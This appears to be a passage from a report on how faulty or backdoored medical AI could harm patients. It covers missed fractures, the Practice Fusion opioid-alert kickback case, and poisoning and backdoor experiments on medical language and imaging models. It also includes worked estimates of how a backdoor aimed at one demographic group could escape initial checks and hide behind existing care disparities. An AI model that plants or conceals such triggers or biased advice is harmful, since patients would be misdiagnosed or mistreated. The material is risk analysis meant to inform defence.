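Studies of surgical delay give a rough idea of how much lost time harms patients. In a 2017 JAMA study, Pincus and colleagues compared patients in Ontario who had hip surgery more than 24 hours after arriving with matched patients who had it sooner. Within 30 days, 6.5% of those who waited longer had died, compared with 5.8% of the others. Despite the matching, sicker patients may have waited longer, as in the studies of cancer surgery.

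The HIP ATTACK trial (The Lancet, 2020) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 2,970 patients to two groups. The median time from diagnosis to surgery was 6 hours in one group and 24 hours in the other. Within 90 days, 9% and 10% of patients had died, a difference that could be due to chance. So a delay of some hours probably has little effect on survival. Neither study covers patients who spend a week at home with an undiagnosed broken hip. These patients may also develop blood clots or pneumonia from lying still.

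A missed neck fracture is rarer but can be far worse. If the fracture is unstable, movement can push bone into the spinal cord. In a 1993 paper in the Journal of Trauma, Davis and colleagues identified 740 patients with cervical spine injuries. Doctors missed the injury or diagnosed it late in 34 of them, and 10 of those 34 suffered permanent nerve damage as a result.

The 29% rate probably overstates the danger of a typical missed neck fracture today. Researchers are more likely to learn of a miss if it ends badly, and the most common error in that study was failing to take adequate X-rays. Hospitals now use CT for most adults with a serious neck injury, so a model that reads CTs would matter most.

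In children, many missed fractures heal well because growing bone can straighten itself, but some do not. A break through a growth plate can stop part of the bone from growing, and certain elbow fractures may fail to join if the pieces are not held in place. The child may be left with a crooked or stiff arm that needs surgery years later.

A fracture can also be the first sign that somebody is hurting a child. Ravichandiran and colleagues (Pediatrics, 2010) reviewed 258 children under three with fractures from abuse. For 54 of them (21%), a doctor had seen the child earlier and missed the abuse. The median time from that first visit to the right diagnosis was eight days, during which the child could have been injured again. Doctors can miss abuse even when they see the fracture, if they believe a false account of how it happened. If a model hides the fracture, they have no reason to ask for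 an account.

### What fracture software does in practice

In January 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, said hospitals could use four fracture-detection products in urgent care while they collected more evidence. A health professional still has to look at every X-ray. NICE estimated that emergency departments miss 3% to 10% of fractures, so a product that works could prevent many errors.

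One of the four products comes from Milvue, a French company. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested Milvue's software on 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease, who had 206 fractures across 107 examinations. The software recognised 86.2% of the examinations that contained a fracture and located 61.2% of the individual fractures. In an earlier study of ordinary children, it had found 93.6% of abnormal cases. Nobody had attacked the software, and the researchers think it did worse because these children's bones look unusual. This is a real example of a generally good model working poorly for a particular group of patients.

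Most of the software's errors were misses when counted by fracture (80 misses and 62 false alarms), but not when counted by examination (9 misses and 18 false alarms). A child with several fractures counts as correctly identified even if the software finds only one. That is enough to alert a doctor, but it could leave another fracture untreated.

The researchers write that radiologists frequently overruled the software when it missed a fracture. Most of the radiologists contradicted the software on 52 misses, but that count is based on what they had marked before seeing its output, so it doesn't show that they held to their view once the software disagreed.

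In the second round of readings, with AI, each radiologist removed an average of about 35 fracture marks in line with the software's output, and 16 of those were on real fractures. Each also marked about 13 more real fractures that the software had flagged. After all changes, the average number of missed fractures rose from 41 to 47, although overall accuracy improved because false alarms fell.

The radiologists had a special interest in children, and most were consultants. An emergency doctor on a night shift might find it harder to disagree with the AI. But the radiologists had no medical history or earlier X-rays, which would help in a real clinic. Four fifths of the fractures were already healing, so missing one was often less serious than missing a fresh break.

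### Time, rescue and permanent damage

A missed bleed generally leaves less time to correct the error than a missed fracture, but a neck fracture can be just as urgent. The table shows typical patterns, and individual patients vary a great deal.

| Missed finding | Time to serious harm | What might reveal it | What later treatment can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst aneurysm | Hours to days | A second reading, or a test of spinal fluid | Doctors can close the aneurysm, but damage from a second bleed is often permanent |
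| Bleed that presses on the brain | Minutes to days | Drowsiness or confusion that prompts a new scan | Surgery can relieve the pressure if it comes early enough |
| Bleed before a clot-dissolving drug | Minutes to hours | The stroke team's own look at the scan | Doctors can stop the drug, but often too late to prevent damage |
| Hip fracture | Days | Pain, or trouble walking | Surgery is still possible but may be more extensive |
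| Unstable neck fracture | From the next movement onwards | Neck pain, numbness or weakness | Little, once the spinal cord is badly injured |
| Child's arm or leg fracture | Days to weeks | Continuing pain or a visible deformity | Often most of the damage |
| Fracture from abuse | Whenever the abuser strikes again | Bruises, older fractures or an implausible account | The child can be made safe, but further injuries may last |

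A second reading helps most when it happens before the patient is harmed and does not depend on the same software. The Stockholm hospital's second reading found most of the bleeds that the first reader had missed, but it could take a few days. That delay would often be acceptable for a child's wrist fracture but too long for a ruptured aneurysm.

Continuing pain brings many patients with missed fractures back, which gives them another chance at diagnosis. A repeat X-ray could set off the same trigger, but the usual next step for a suspected hip fracture is a CT or MRI, which a model built for X-rays does not read. A patient with a missed brain bleed is more likely to have a second head CT, which the same compromised model might well process too.

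## Inappropriate medication and unnecessary procedures from decision support

A fault in treatment software can lead a doctor to order a drug, scan or operation that the patient doesn't need, or to leave out one they do need. Between 2016 and 2019, a US medical records company altered such software for gain, showing doctors pain alerts that an opioid maker had paid for and helped to write. That case involved no AI model, and the evidence on poisoned models comes from laboratory experiments.

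### From advice to a prescription or an order

The oldest kind of decision support is the alert, a message that appears when a patient's record meets some condition, such as two drugs that interact. Prescribers can ignore a wrong alert, and they often ignore alerts in general. Van der Sijs and colleagues (Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. This habit gives some protection against false warnings but doesn't help when a warning is missing, because a doctor who relies on the software to spot interactions has no reason to look further.

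Other software ranks the options or fills one in beforehand, so the doctor has to make an effort to choose something else. Delgado and colleagues (Journal of General Internal Medicine, 2018) studied two emergency departments that made ten tablets the default quantity for opioid prescriptions. The share of prescriptions for ten tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%. Those hospitals wanted to reduce opioid use, but a default could just as easily increase it.

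A language model can draft a whole note, including the treatment plan, for the doctor to read and sign. A wrong drug may then appear in an otherwise correct note. High accuracy can make clinicians more likely to accept the remaining errors, according to *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from language models. An agent also enters the order itself. If it doesn't wait for a signature, the first person who can stop a wrong order is the pharmacist for a prescription, or someone in the imaging department for a scan.

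In two hospitals that Bates and colleagues studied (JAMA, 1995), these later checks caught 48% of potentially harmful ordering errors. But a pharmacist can most easily spot a mistake visible in the prescription, such as a tenfold overdose. An ordinary dose of a drug the patient doesn't need looks like any other prescription. A pharmacist may also have no way to know that a diagnosis is wrong, as when a doctor prescribes a blood thinner after software has missed a bleed.

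### The Practice Fusion alerts

Practice Fusion gave doctors' offices free software for patient records and earned part of its income from drug companies that sponsored alerts. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, which act for many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

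Prosecutors did not name the opioid maker. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) cites a Reuters report identifying it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to federal charges that covered its payments to Practice Fusion.

According to the criminal charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Practice Fusion, Inc* (2020), the two companies began talks in 2013 by discussing a tool to screen patients for their risk of opioid abuse, but they did not pursue it. By 2015 the opioid maker worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion proposed an alert that would target, among others, patients who had never taken opioids. One version of its sales model predicted 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue for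 the opioid maker. Practice Fusion's staff left the predicted return out of the written pitch and explained it aloud.

The finished product, which went live in July 2016, was a series of three alerts:

- The first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score.
- The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire for patients who had scored at least 4 out of 10 twice in three months, or who had a diagnosis of chronic pain.
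- The third asked for a follow-up plan and offered a menu of ten options in alphabetical order, from add-on drugs to surgery.

Opioid therapy was one of the ten options the doctor could choose, with the extended-release kind mentioned in brackets. The menu presented extended-release opioids, physical therapy and ordinary painkillers as equal options, and nothing on the screen would have looked strange. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had advised against this in its March 2016 guideline, which recommended other treatments over opioids for chronic pain and told doctors who did start an opioid to begin with a short-acting one. Staff at both companies had read the guideline while designing the alerts.

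The alerts appeared more than 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed them in spring 2019. Doctors who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not, which prosecutors said resulted in tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. Even 100,000 additional prescriptions would be only one for every 2,300 alerts, so an individual doctor could hardly have noticed a change.

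The charges don't show whether the two groups of doctors were otherwise alike. They also include the number of prescriptions but not of addictions or overdoses, so they can't be used to work out how many patients were harmed.

The opioid alert came from one of 14 sponsorship deals that the government described. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" between 2014 and 2019 after receiving alerts that drug companies had helped design. Practice Fusion admitted wrongdoing only over the opioid alert, and the claims about the other 13 deals remain allegations.

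### How the scheme came to light

No clinical check appears to have exposed the scheme. The two companies did monitor the alerts, but for their effect on sales. At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion reported a general shift from short-acting to extended-release opioids. It also presented data in which extended-release opioids were the least effective of the treatments compared, with pain falling in only 39% of the patients who took them. (Doctors may give these drugs to the patients in the worst pain, so that comparison is not a fair test.)

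A lawyer for the opioid maker had reservations about the programme at that meeting and considered pausing it, but it continued. By the end of November the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits, less than 10% of the eventual total.

The companies then reported, in a poster at a public symposium, that the share of care plans mentioning opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. They left out what doctors had prescribed, so a reader could have concluded that the alerts were reducing opioid use.

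Investigators found the scheme while looking into software certification. Their inquiry into Practice Fusion began in March 2017 as an offshoot of a case about false certification at another records company, eClinicalWorks, according to Bricker Graydon's *EHR vendor Practice Fusion agrees to $145 million settlement*. In March 2019 a grand jury subpoenaed Practice Fusion for information about kickbacks as well as certification, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Allscripts' Practice Fusion receives grand jury subpoena related to EHR certification*. The alerts were removed about a month later. Prosecutors acknowledged to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days that they might never have discovered the scheme without a lawsuit over a patient's death that had nothing to do with either company.

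Practice Fusion employees wrote the rules for its alerts openly inside the company and discussed them by email, so the alerts were not a backdoor. Anyone with access could have read the conditions that set off each alert. A backdoored model contains no such list, so an inspector would have to discover the condition by testing. The settlement requires an independent organisation to approve every sponsored alert before Practice Fusion can use it. That is a sensible remedy for written rules, but a backdoored model could easily pass the same kind of review.

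The case is therefore strong evidence about what might follow if a poisoned model worked, but only weak evidence that one would work. A company was willing to pay for biased advice, and small changes in prescribing added up across tens of thousands of doctors' offices. Users could see the alerts for almost three years, but one Atlanta dermatologist who had used the software for five years told the Los Angeles Times she didn't recall seeing that kind of alert.

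### Poisoned medical language models

In the best-known experiment on poisoned medical text, Alber and colleagues (Nature Medicine, 2025) trained small language models after replacing 0.001% of the training text with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 fake articles, which cost about $5 to generate. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, while scores on standard language tests did not change.

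The increase is modest, and the attack had no trigger. Anyone who asked the model about vaccines could receive the misinformation, so the experiment shows data poisoning without a backdoor. The researchers also built a filter that compares a model's statements with a database of medical facts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, according to NYU Langone, where the research took place. The review gives the filter's precision as 81.3%, so nearly one in five warnings was false.

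*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect on drug and scan recommendations. The researchers took 1,200 discharge notes from a Boston hospital's critical care units and used 1,000 to fine-tune existing models. The poisoned training answers added either a list of unneeded scans or the drugs ibuprofen and warfarin, which can cause serious bleeding when taken together. The table shows how often three of the models recommended each item for 200 other patients after training on clean answers and after training on poisoned ones.

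| Recommendation | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug pair | 1% → 77% | 0.5% → 60% | 5% → 95% |
| Ultrasound | 20% → 77% | 50% → 97% | 36% → 100% |
| CT | 58% → 89% | 75% → 92% | 74% → 97% |
| X-ray | 33% → 62% | 72% → 98% | 88% → 100% |
| MRI | 22% → 85% | 46% → 97% | 47% → 98% |

For GPT-4, this comes to about 1.8 additional types of scan per patient. The poisoned models also gave advice that was dangerous in less obvious ways, recommending ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

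This attack also had no hidden trigger, so the result is limited evidence about backdoors. A pharmacist who received warfarin and ibuprofen prescriptions for three quarters of a hospital's patients would raise the alarm on the first day. An attack that gave the same advice for only a small group of patients would be harder to notice, but Yang and colleagues did not test one. No doctor saw the advice, so the study can't show how often doctors would have followed it. The three models in the table date from 2024. Newer models were no more resistant than older ones in this experiment, but that may not be true of models from late 2026.

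The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. Harmful advice became more common as the share of poisoned answers rose, and for CT and X-ray it levelled off once around 75% of the training notes (750 of 1,000) were poisoned. This is hard to reconcile with Abtahi and colleagues' claim that a few hundred samples are enough, though the attack had no rare trigger to keep the clean answers from weakening it.

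Yang and colleagues report that the poisoning barely affected scores on medical exams, which is mostly right. GPT-4o scored 80.2% on one set of exam questions after training on the poisoned drug answers, against 80.8% after clean training. On a second test it scored 61.2% against 67.7%, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But a clean model trained on the scan task scored only 61.6% on that test, so a hospital would need to compare the poisoned model with an otherwise identical clean one to recognise the lower score as a warning.

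An attacker may not need to tamper with training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted false medical facts by directly editing about 1% of a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Yang and colleagues also added a malicious instruction to the prompt where the user could not see it. GPT-4 then recommended the dangerous drug pair for 81% of patients, slightly more often than after poisoned training. For tools that retrieve documents or take actions, hidden instructions in the material they read are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*.

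The backdoor in *BadToken* added false treatment advice to descriptions of chest X-rays. Its trigger was an "L" mark like those radiographers put on X-rays to show the patient's left side. Such a mark would draw no attention, and it is unrelated to age, sex or race.

The added sentence told the reader to use a medicine called "badtoken", which doesn't exist, so any doctor would notice. The model also gave this advice for one of the 50 X-rays without the trigger. In a separate test on everyday photographs, further training on 500 clean images removed a backdoor that added a sentence, but one that swapped one word for another still worked 98% of the time. A backdoor that swapped drug names might therefore be harder to remove and to spot, but the researchers did not test this in a medical setting.

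Abtahi and colleagues describe a subtler, hypothetical attack that biases drug advice. An insider corrupts the clinician ratings that a model learns from, and the model begins to favour certain drugs. They estimate that discovery would take 6 to 12 months, because the bias would look like ordinary variation between clinicians. That seems plausible for a slight bias, and Practice Fusion's alerts lasted longer. But the estimate does not come from an experiment, and the attacks on drug advice that researchers have measured were far less subtle.

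### Undertreated pain

Abtahi and colleagues also suggest that a backdoored model could recommend too little pain relief for certain groups. Some groups already receive less pain relief than others. Goyal and colleagues (JAMA Pediatrics, 2015) found that about 21% of Black children received an opioid during US emergency visits for appendicitis between 2003 and 2010, compared with 43% of white children. The gap remained among children in severe pain.

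A similar difference exists among adults. Morden and colleagues (New England Journal of Medicine, 2021) studied disabled Medicare patients under 65 in 310 US health systems. Black and white patients were about equally likely to receive an opioid, but the average yearly dose was 36% lower for Black patients. Clinicians' false beliefs may be part of the reason. Hoffman and colleagues (PNAS, 2016) surveyed white medical students and junior doctors, and about half endorsed at least one false statement about biological differences, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who endorsed such statements rated a Black patient's pain as lower and chose less appropriate treatment.

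A smaller opioid dose lowers the risk of addiction, so it is not always worse care. But a child with appendicitis who gets no effective painkiller suffers for no benefit. Severe pain after surgery can also keep patients from walking or breathing deeply, which makes blood clots and pneumonia more likely.

None of the poisoning experiments above tried to make a model recommend too little pain treatment for one group. Doing so would probably be easier than making an imaging model miss one group's tumours, because patient records often state age, sex and race. There is some evidence that clinicians would follow such advice. In the crisis hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues, clinicians' decisions showed a racial disparity when they were given biased instructions, but not otherwise.

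This harm would leave less evidence than a missed bleed. A radiologist can recheck an old CT and see the blood, but no later test can establish how much pain a patient was in. The closest thing to a reference diagnosis is the patient's own account, and a clinician who doubts that account may record a lower score. Pain scores taken before and after treatment would help, provided staff record them equally often for all patients.

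### False alarms and the procedures that follow

Backdoors can also produce false alarms, such as the false melanomas in Luo and Shu's experiment. Clinicians often accept false alarms, but unlike missed findings, these lead to more tests. Each test is a chance to discover the error before the patient has major treatment, though the tests themselves can also do harm.

Needle biopsy of the lung is a good example, because doctors use it to check suspicious spots on scans. Wiener and colleagues (Annals of Internal Medicine, 2011) analysed 15,865 of these biopsies in four US states. In 15.0% of them, air leaked into the chest and the lung partly or fully collapsed. In 6.6% of the biopsies, the leak was serious enough for doctors to insert a chest tube. Significant bleeding followed 1.0% of the biopsies.

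Few false alarms on a chest X-ray would lead to a biopsy. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, a false "abnormal" result raised the share of healthy patients for whom radiologists wanted a CT by 29 to 35 percentage points. At that rate, a backdoor that made a model flag 1,000 healthy people would cause roughly 290 to 350 extra CTs. Most would show nothing, but a few would reveal a harmless spot that the doctor can't dismiss. If 3% (an invented figure) of the CTs led to a biopsy, there would be about ten biopsies and one or two collapsed lungs.

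The extra CTs also carry a small risk of cancer. Smith-Bindman and colleagues (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2025) projected that the 93 million CT examinations performed in the United States in 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers. That is roughly one cancer per 900 examinations, so 350 extra scans would cause an average of 0.4 cancers. The projection relies on a model of how low doses of radiation affect the body, and the risk varies with the patient's age and the body part scanned.

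Unnecessary surgery is a greater risk when the false alarm comes late in diagnosis. A biopsy can correct an X-ray model's error, but if the model reading the biopsy slides is wrong, the surgeon may have no further test, and the pathologist becomes the last effective check. Khan and colleagues successfully attacked two models that read tissue slides but did not test whether pathologists would have caught the errors.

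Thyroid cancer screening in South Korea illustrates how unneeded surgery can harm patients. Widespread ultrasound screening found many small cancers that would probably never have caused symptoms, and most of these patients had all or part of the thyroid removed. Ahn, Kim and Welch (New England Journal of Medicine, 2014) report that 11% of those who had surgery developed a lasting shortage of the hormone that controls calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Unlike people who receive a false-positive diagnosis, these patients did have cancer, but the operation can cause the same injuries in both groups.

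### Prescribing without a clinician

Most decision support still needs a clinician to approve a prescription, but in January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions without a clinician approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for people who already take them, and excludes opioids and other controlled substances. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software works alone.

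The exclusions rule out a repeat of the Practice Fusion case, and a pharmacist still dispenses the drug. But the pharmacist may miss an error in a renewal, such as a dose that is no longer safe because the patient's kidneys have begun to fail.

The initial check would probably catch a fault that affects everyone, but it could easily miss a backdoor. Suppose that 8% of patients belong to the affected group, that 5% of all renewals should be refused, and that the backdoor makes the software approve half of the group's renewals that should be refused. On average, the first 250 renewals would include 20 from the group, one of which should be refused. The physicians would see an average of 0.5 wrongful approvals, with a 61% chance of seeing none. Over the next 10,000 renewals, the software would wrongly approve about 20.

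Some medical devices already adjust drug doses without a person approving each change. In 2016, the FDA approved the first insulin pump that automatically changes its background dose in response to a glucose sensor. A clinician prescribes the pump and sets it up, and the patient can switch the automatic mode off.

US law could eventually let AI systems prescribe new drugs as well as renew existing prescriptions. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, proposed that an AI system could count as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The system's mistaken prescriptions would go straight to the pharmacist, who usually knows less about the patient than the doctor it replaced.

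## How a failure in one group adds to existing disparities and resembles them

Some groups of patients already get later diagnoses and fewer scans than others. A backdoor that hid disease in one of these groups would widen the gap. The gap could also conceal the backdoor, because hospital staff who see worse results for the group may attribute them to the existing disparity.

### Gaps that exist without AI

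In Philadelphia, women with breast cancer were more likely to have advanced disease at diagnosis if they lived in a deprived neighbourhood, were Black or lacked private insurance, according to *Association of Neighborhood Deprivation with Stage at Diagnosis and Treatment Delay*. The paper gives these differences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 2 means one group has twice the odds of another. The last column of the table converts the ratios to percentages, using an invented figure of 10% for the share of the comparison group with advanced disease.

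| Group | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share with advanced disease, if 10% in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived neighbourhoods | Least deprived | 1.48 | 14% |
| Black women | White women | 1.35 | 13% |
| Women on Medicaid | Privately insured | 1.94 | 18% |
| Uninsured women | Privately insured | 2.21 | 20% |

Medicaid is the US public insurance for people on low incomes, and the strength of its link with late diagnosis varies widely between studies. *Disparities in Timeliness of Cancer Diagnosis Across a Multi-Site Academic Health System* reports an odds ratio of only 1.16 across several cancers. *Impact of Medicaid Enrollment Timing on Tumor Stage at Diagnosis and Survival* reports odds ratios for late-stage breast cancer, compared with patients not on Medicaid, of 2.05 for women who enrolled before diagnosis and 3.41 for those who enrolled after. The second figure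 is probably higher partly because falling seriously ill is a common reason to apply for Medicaid.

Emergency departments also miss strokes more often in some groups than in others. Newman-Toker and colleagues (Diagnosis, 2014) looked for stroke patients whom an emergency department had recently sent home with a diagnosis such as headache or dizziness. This had happened to women 33% more often than to men, and to patients from minority groups 20% to 30% more often than to white patients. *Sex-based inequities in prehospital stroke identification*, a conference abstract by Moghib and Meshref covering 1.19 million patients, reports that women were 8% less likely than men to have a stroke correctly identified before they reached hospital. But *An analysis of racial inequities in emergency department triage* found no significant racial difference in how urgently US departments ranked patients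 with stroke-like symptoms.

A model that reads scans can help only patients who are scanned. *An analysis of disparities in imaging for suspected traumatic brain injury* (Avila Misciagno, Dancy and colleagues, 2025) used a national survey of US emergency visits from 2010 to 2021. The odds of imaging were 30% lower for Black patients than for white patients, 16% lower for Medicaid patients than for the privately insured, and 11% lower for women than for men. If 65% of white patients' visits included imaging, 30% lower odds would mean that about 57% of Black patients' visits did. *Images in Black and White* reports that among older people with abdominal pain, 67.0% of white patients and 52.8% of Black patients had a CT or ultrasound.

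Emergency departments order many scans that patients don't need, so fewer scans do not always mean worse care. Avila Misciagno and colleagues counted any visit for a headache or a car accident as a suspected brain injury, so some of the patients without a scan probably didn't need one. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* suggests that Black patients get fewer unnecessary tests and have more missed diagnoses, but its data covered only the unnecessary tests.

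### Gaps in models that nobody attacked

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on up to 707,626 chest X-rays and measured how often they wrongly labelled sick patients healthy. In the collection with the most patient detail, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those on Medicaid. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the models were biased towards labelling them healthy rather than simply less accurate for them. In another collection the pattern reversed, and men and patients over 80 were wrongly labelled healthy most often, although the figure for the over-80s came from only 37 images.

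Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (Nature Medicine, 2022) objected that the test images had the same flaws as the training images. Software had extracted the diagnoses from written reports, and if it made more mistakes for some groups, a gap could appear even with a fair model. Younger patients are also healthier on average, which could make a model more likely to label them healthy even if the data had no faults.

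*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that these problems also occur in CheXzero, a newer kind of model that learns from pairs of X-rays and reports instead of a list of diagnoses. CheXzero again called women, younger patients and Black patients healthy too often, and Black women even more often. On 666 X-rays that three radiologists had also read, its gaps between groups were larger than the radiologists'. On a Spanish collection, the gap between the sexes exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest gap, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, is based on 102 images. The paper's p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, appear to come from comparing 1,000 resamplings of the same few hundred X-rays, so they greatly overstate how certain the comparison with radiologists is.

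*Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for another pretrained model. That model's performance in recognising fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower, in relative terms, for Black patients.

These were research models, and evidence on software that hospitals use is thinner and more mixed. In *Sociodemographic biases in a commercial AI model for intracranial hemorrhage detection*, Trang, Putman and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial product on 9,736 head CTs from one US health system. It detected 85% of bleeds overall, but only 78.8% in patients from the third of four bands of neighbourhood deprivation, compared with roughly 87% in everyone else. If deprivation were the cause, detection would probably be worst in the fourth band, so the result may reflect chance or something particular to the hospitals those patients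 used. The differences by race and sex were in false alarms. When the software flagged a scan, it was right 66.7% of the time for Black patients and 73.2% for others.

A model can also miss more bleeds in one group because of the kind of bleed that group's members tend to have. Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, tested a product on 48,208 head CTs. It detected 86.8% of fresh bleeds but only 66.8% of old ones. If old bleeds made up 40% of bleeds in one group and 10% in another, with the rest fresh, sensitivity would be 79% in the first and 85% in the second, even if the model took no account of who the patients were. They report that performance varied with demographics, but the text of their abstract gives no figures by group.

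Breast screening has the most reassuring results. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, which covers 306,839 British mammograms, screening with AI as the second reader met its targets in every subgroup by age, breast density and ethnicity. The NHS tests of Google's software in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* also showed no notable gaps between groups. But small groups include few cancers, which makes their results uncertain. For women of mixed ethnicity, the data were compatible with anything from no difference to a sensitivity 16 points below the human reader's. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* had fewer than 300 cancers in 25 of its 29 subgroups. All three studies could therefore have missed a serious fault in one small group.

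Language models allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can change the patient's stated race and nothing else in the case. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* did this with 286 cases and three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Accuracy sometimes differed by race or sex, and four of the ten significant shortfalls by race affected Black patients. No significant differences remained when the models were prompted to reason step by step.

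### How a model can respond to a trait it was never given

An imaging model can infer that a patient is Black or female from the image alone. It converts each image into a long list of numbers that summarise shapes and textures, then computes its answer from the list. Bodies differ with age and sex, and X-rays also differ with the equipment and the hospital, so the list contains clues about the patient. The last step of the calculation can use those clues as readily as it uses signs of disease.

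In the best-known demonstration, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. An earlier version of the study appeared as *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021). The models were scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CTs and 0.81 on mammograms. Body mass index, breast density and the diseases each group had could not explain these scores, and the models still did well on images so degraded that experts could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

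The study shows a capacity, not an attack, and it doesn't establish whether ordinary diagnostic models use that capacity. *Drop the shortcuts* provides some evidence that they can, because the gaps between groups shrank when researchers altered images to disguise demographic information.

CheXzero was not trained to recognise race, and the numbers it computes from an X-ray contained less information about race than about sex or age. A simple classifier using those numbers reached an AUC of 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three experienced radiologists who looked at the same X-rays did little better than chance at identifying race.

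The difference between 0.78 and 0.97 would matter a great deal to an attacker. Suppose a backdoor in the example network hides bleeds whenever a scan's resemblance to the affected group scores above a cut-off, and half the group's scans score above it. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the results are as follows.

| AUC for recognising the group | Bleeds hidden a year in the group | Bleeds hidden a year in other patients | Sensitivity for the whole network |
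|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 190 | 600 | 79% |
| 0.97 | 190 | 17 | 91% |

With the weaker recognition, three quarters of the victims would be outside the group, and the network's overall sensitivity would fall by 16 points, a drop that is hard to overlook. A selective backdoor therefore needs a trait the model can recognise very well. Sex and age probably qualify on chest X-rays. Race may too, if the attacker trains the model to detect it, but nobody has measured this for an attack on head CTs.

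Deleting race from the training records would not prevent any of this. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes the same point about bias in general. Deleting race would also make the failure harder to find, since a hospital can't compare groups it hasn't recorded.

### What a new failure adds to an old gap

The harm a backdoor does depends on whether later care corrects the missed diagnoses in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups each include 1,000 patients with a serious condition, and clinicians initially miss the condition in 50 patients in each group. Later visits and tests correct 70% of the misses in time in the first group, but only 50% in the second. A backdoor then doubles the misses in the second group.

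| Per 1,000 patients with the condition | Other patients | Affected group, no backdoor | Affected group, with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at first | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Share corrected in time | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Never corrected in time | 15 | 25 | 50 |

Before the attack, the affected group has 1.7 times as many uncorrected misses as the other group, a difference of 10 patients per 1,000. With the backdoor, it has 3.3 times as many, a difference of 35 per 1,000. If the same backdoor had affected the group with better follow-up instead, it would have added 15 uncorrected misses per 1,000 rather than 25.

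Poorer follow-up is a realistic assumption for some groups. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which patients from minority groups less often completed the recommended follow-up of spots on the lung. A patient with a false "normal" has no recommendation to follow, so catching the error depends on the patient returning to a doctor with symptoms and on that doctor ordering another test. The gaps in emergency imaging are directly relevant to whether the doctor orders that test.

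Limited access to scans also reduces a group's exposure to the faulty model. If 528 of every 1,000 patients in one group have a scan, compared with 670 in another, the model reads fewer scans from the first group. A backdoor that hid disease on 5% of scans would affect about 26 patients in the first group and 34 in the second. But disease also goes undetected in the patients who had no scan.

An existing gap can also make a new failure look smaller than it is. If the share of cases that clinicians miss rises from 5% to 10% in a well-served group, misses double. If it rises from 15% to 20% in a badly served group, misses increase by a third. Both groups have 50 more missed cases per 1,000, but anyone who judges by relative change will worry more about the first group.

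### Misses that nobody records

A missed diagnosis enters the records only if somebody later makes the right one, so patients who get fewer confirmatory tests have fewer recorded misses. A model could miss more disease in group B than in group A without the records showing the difference, if fewer of group B's missed patients have the later test that would reveal the error.

| | Group A | Group B |
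|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the model | 100 | 140 |
| Share of missed patients whom a later test identifies | 60% | 40% |
| Recorded misses | 60 | 56 |
| True false negative rate | 10% | 14% |
| False negative rate in the records | 6.3% | 6.1% |

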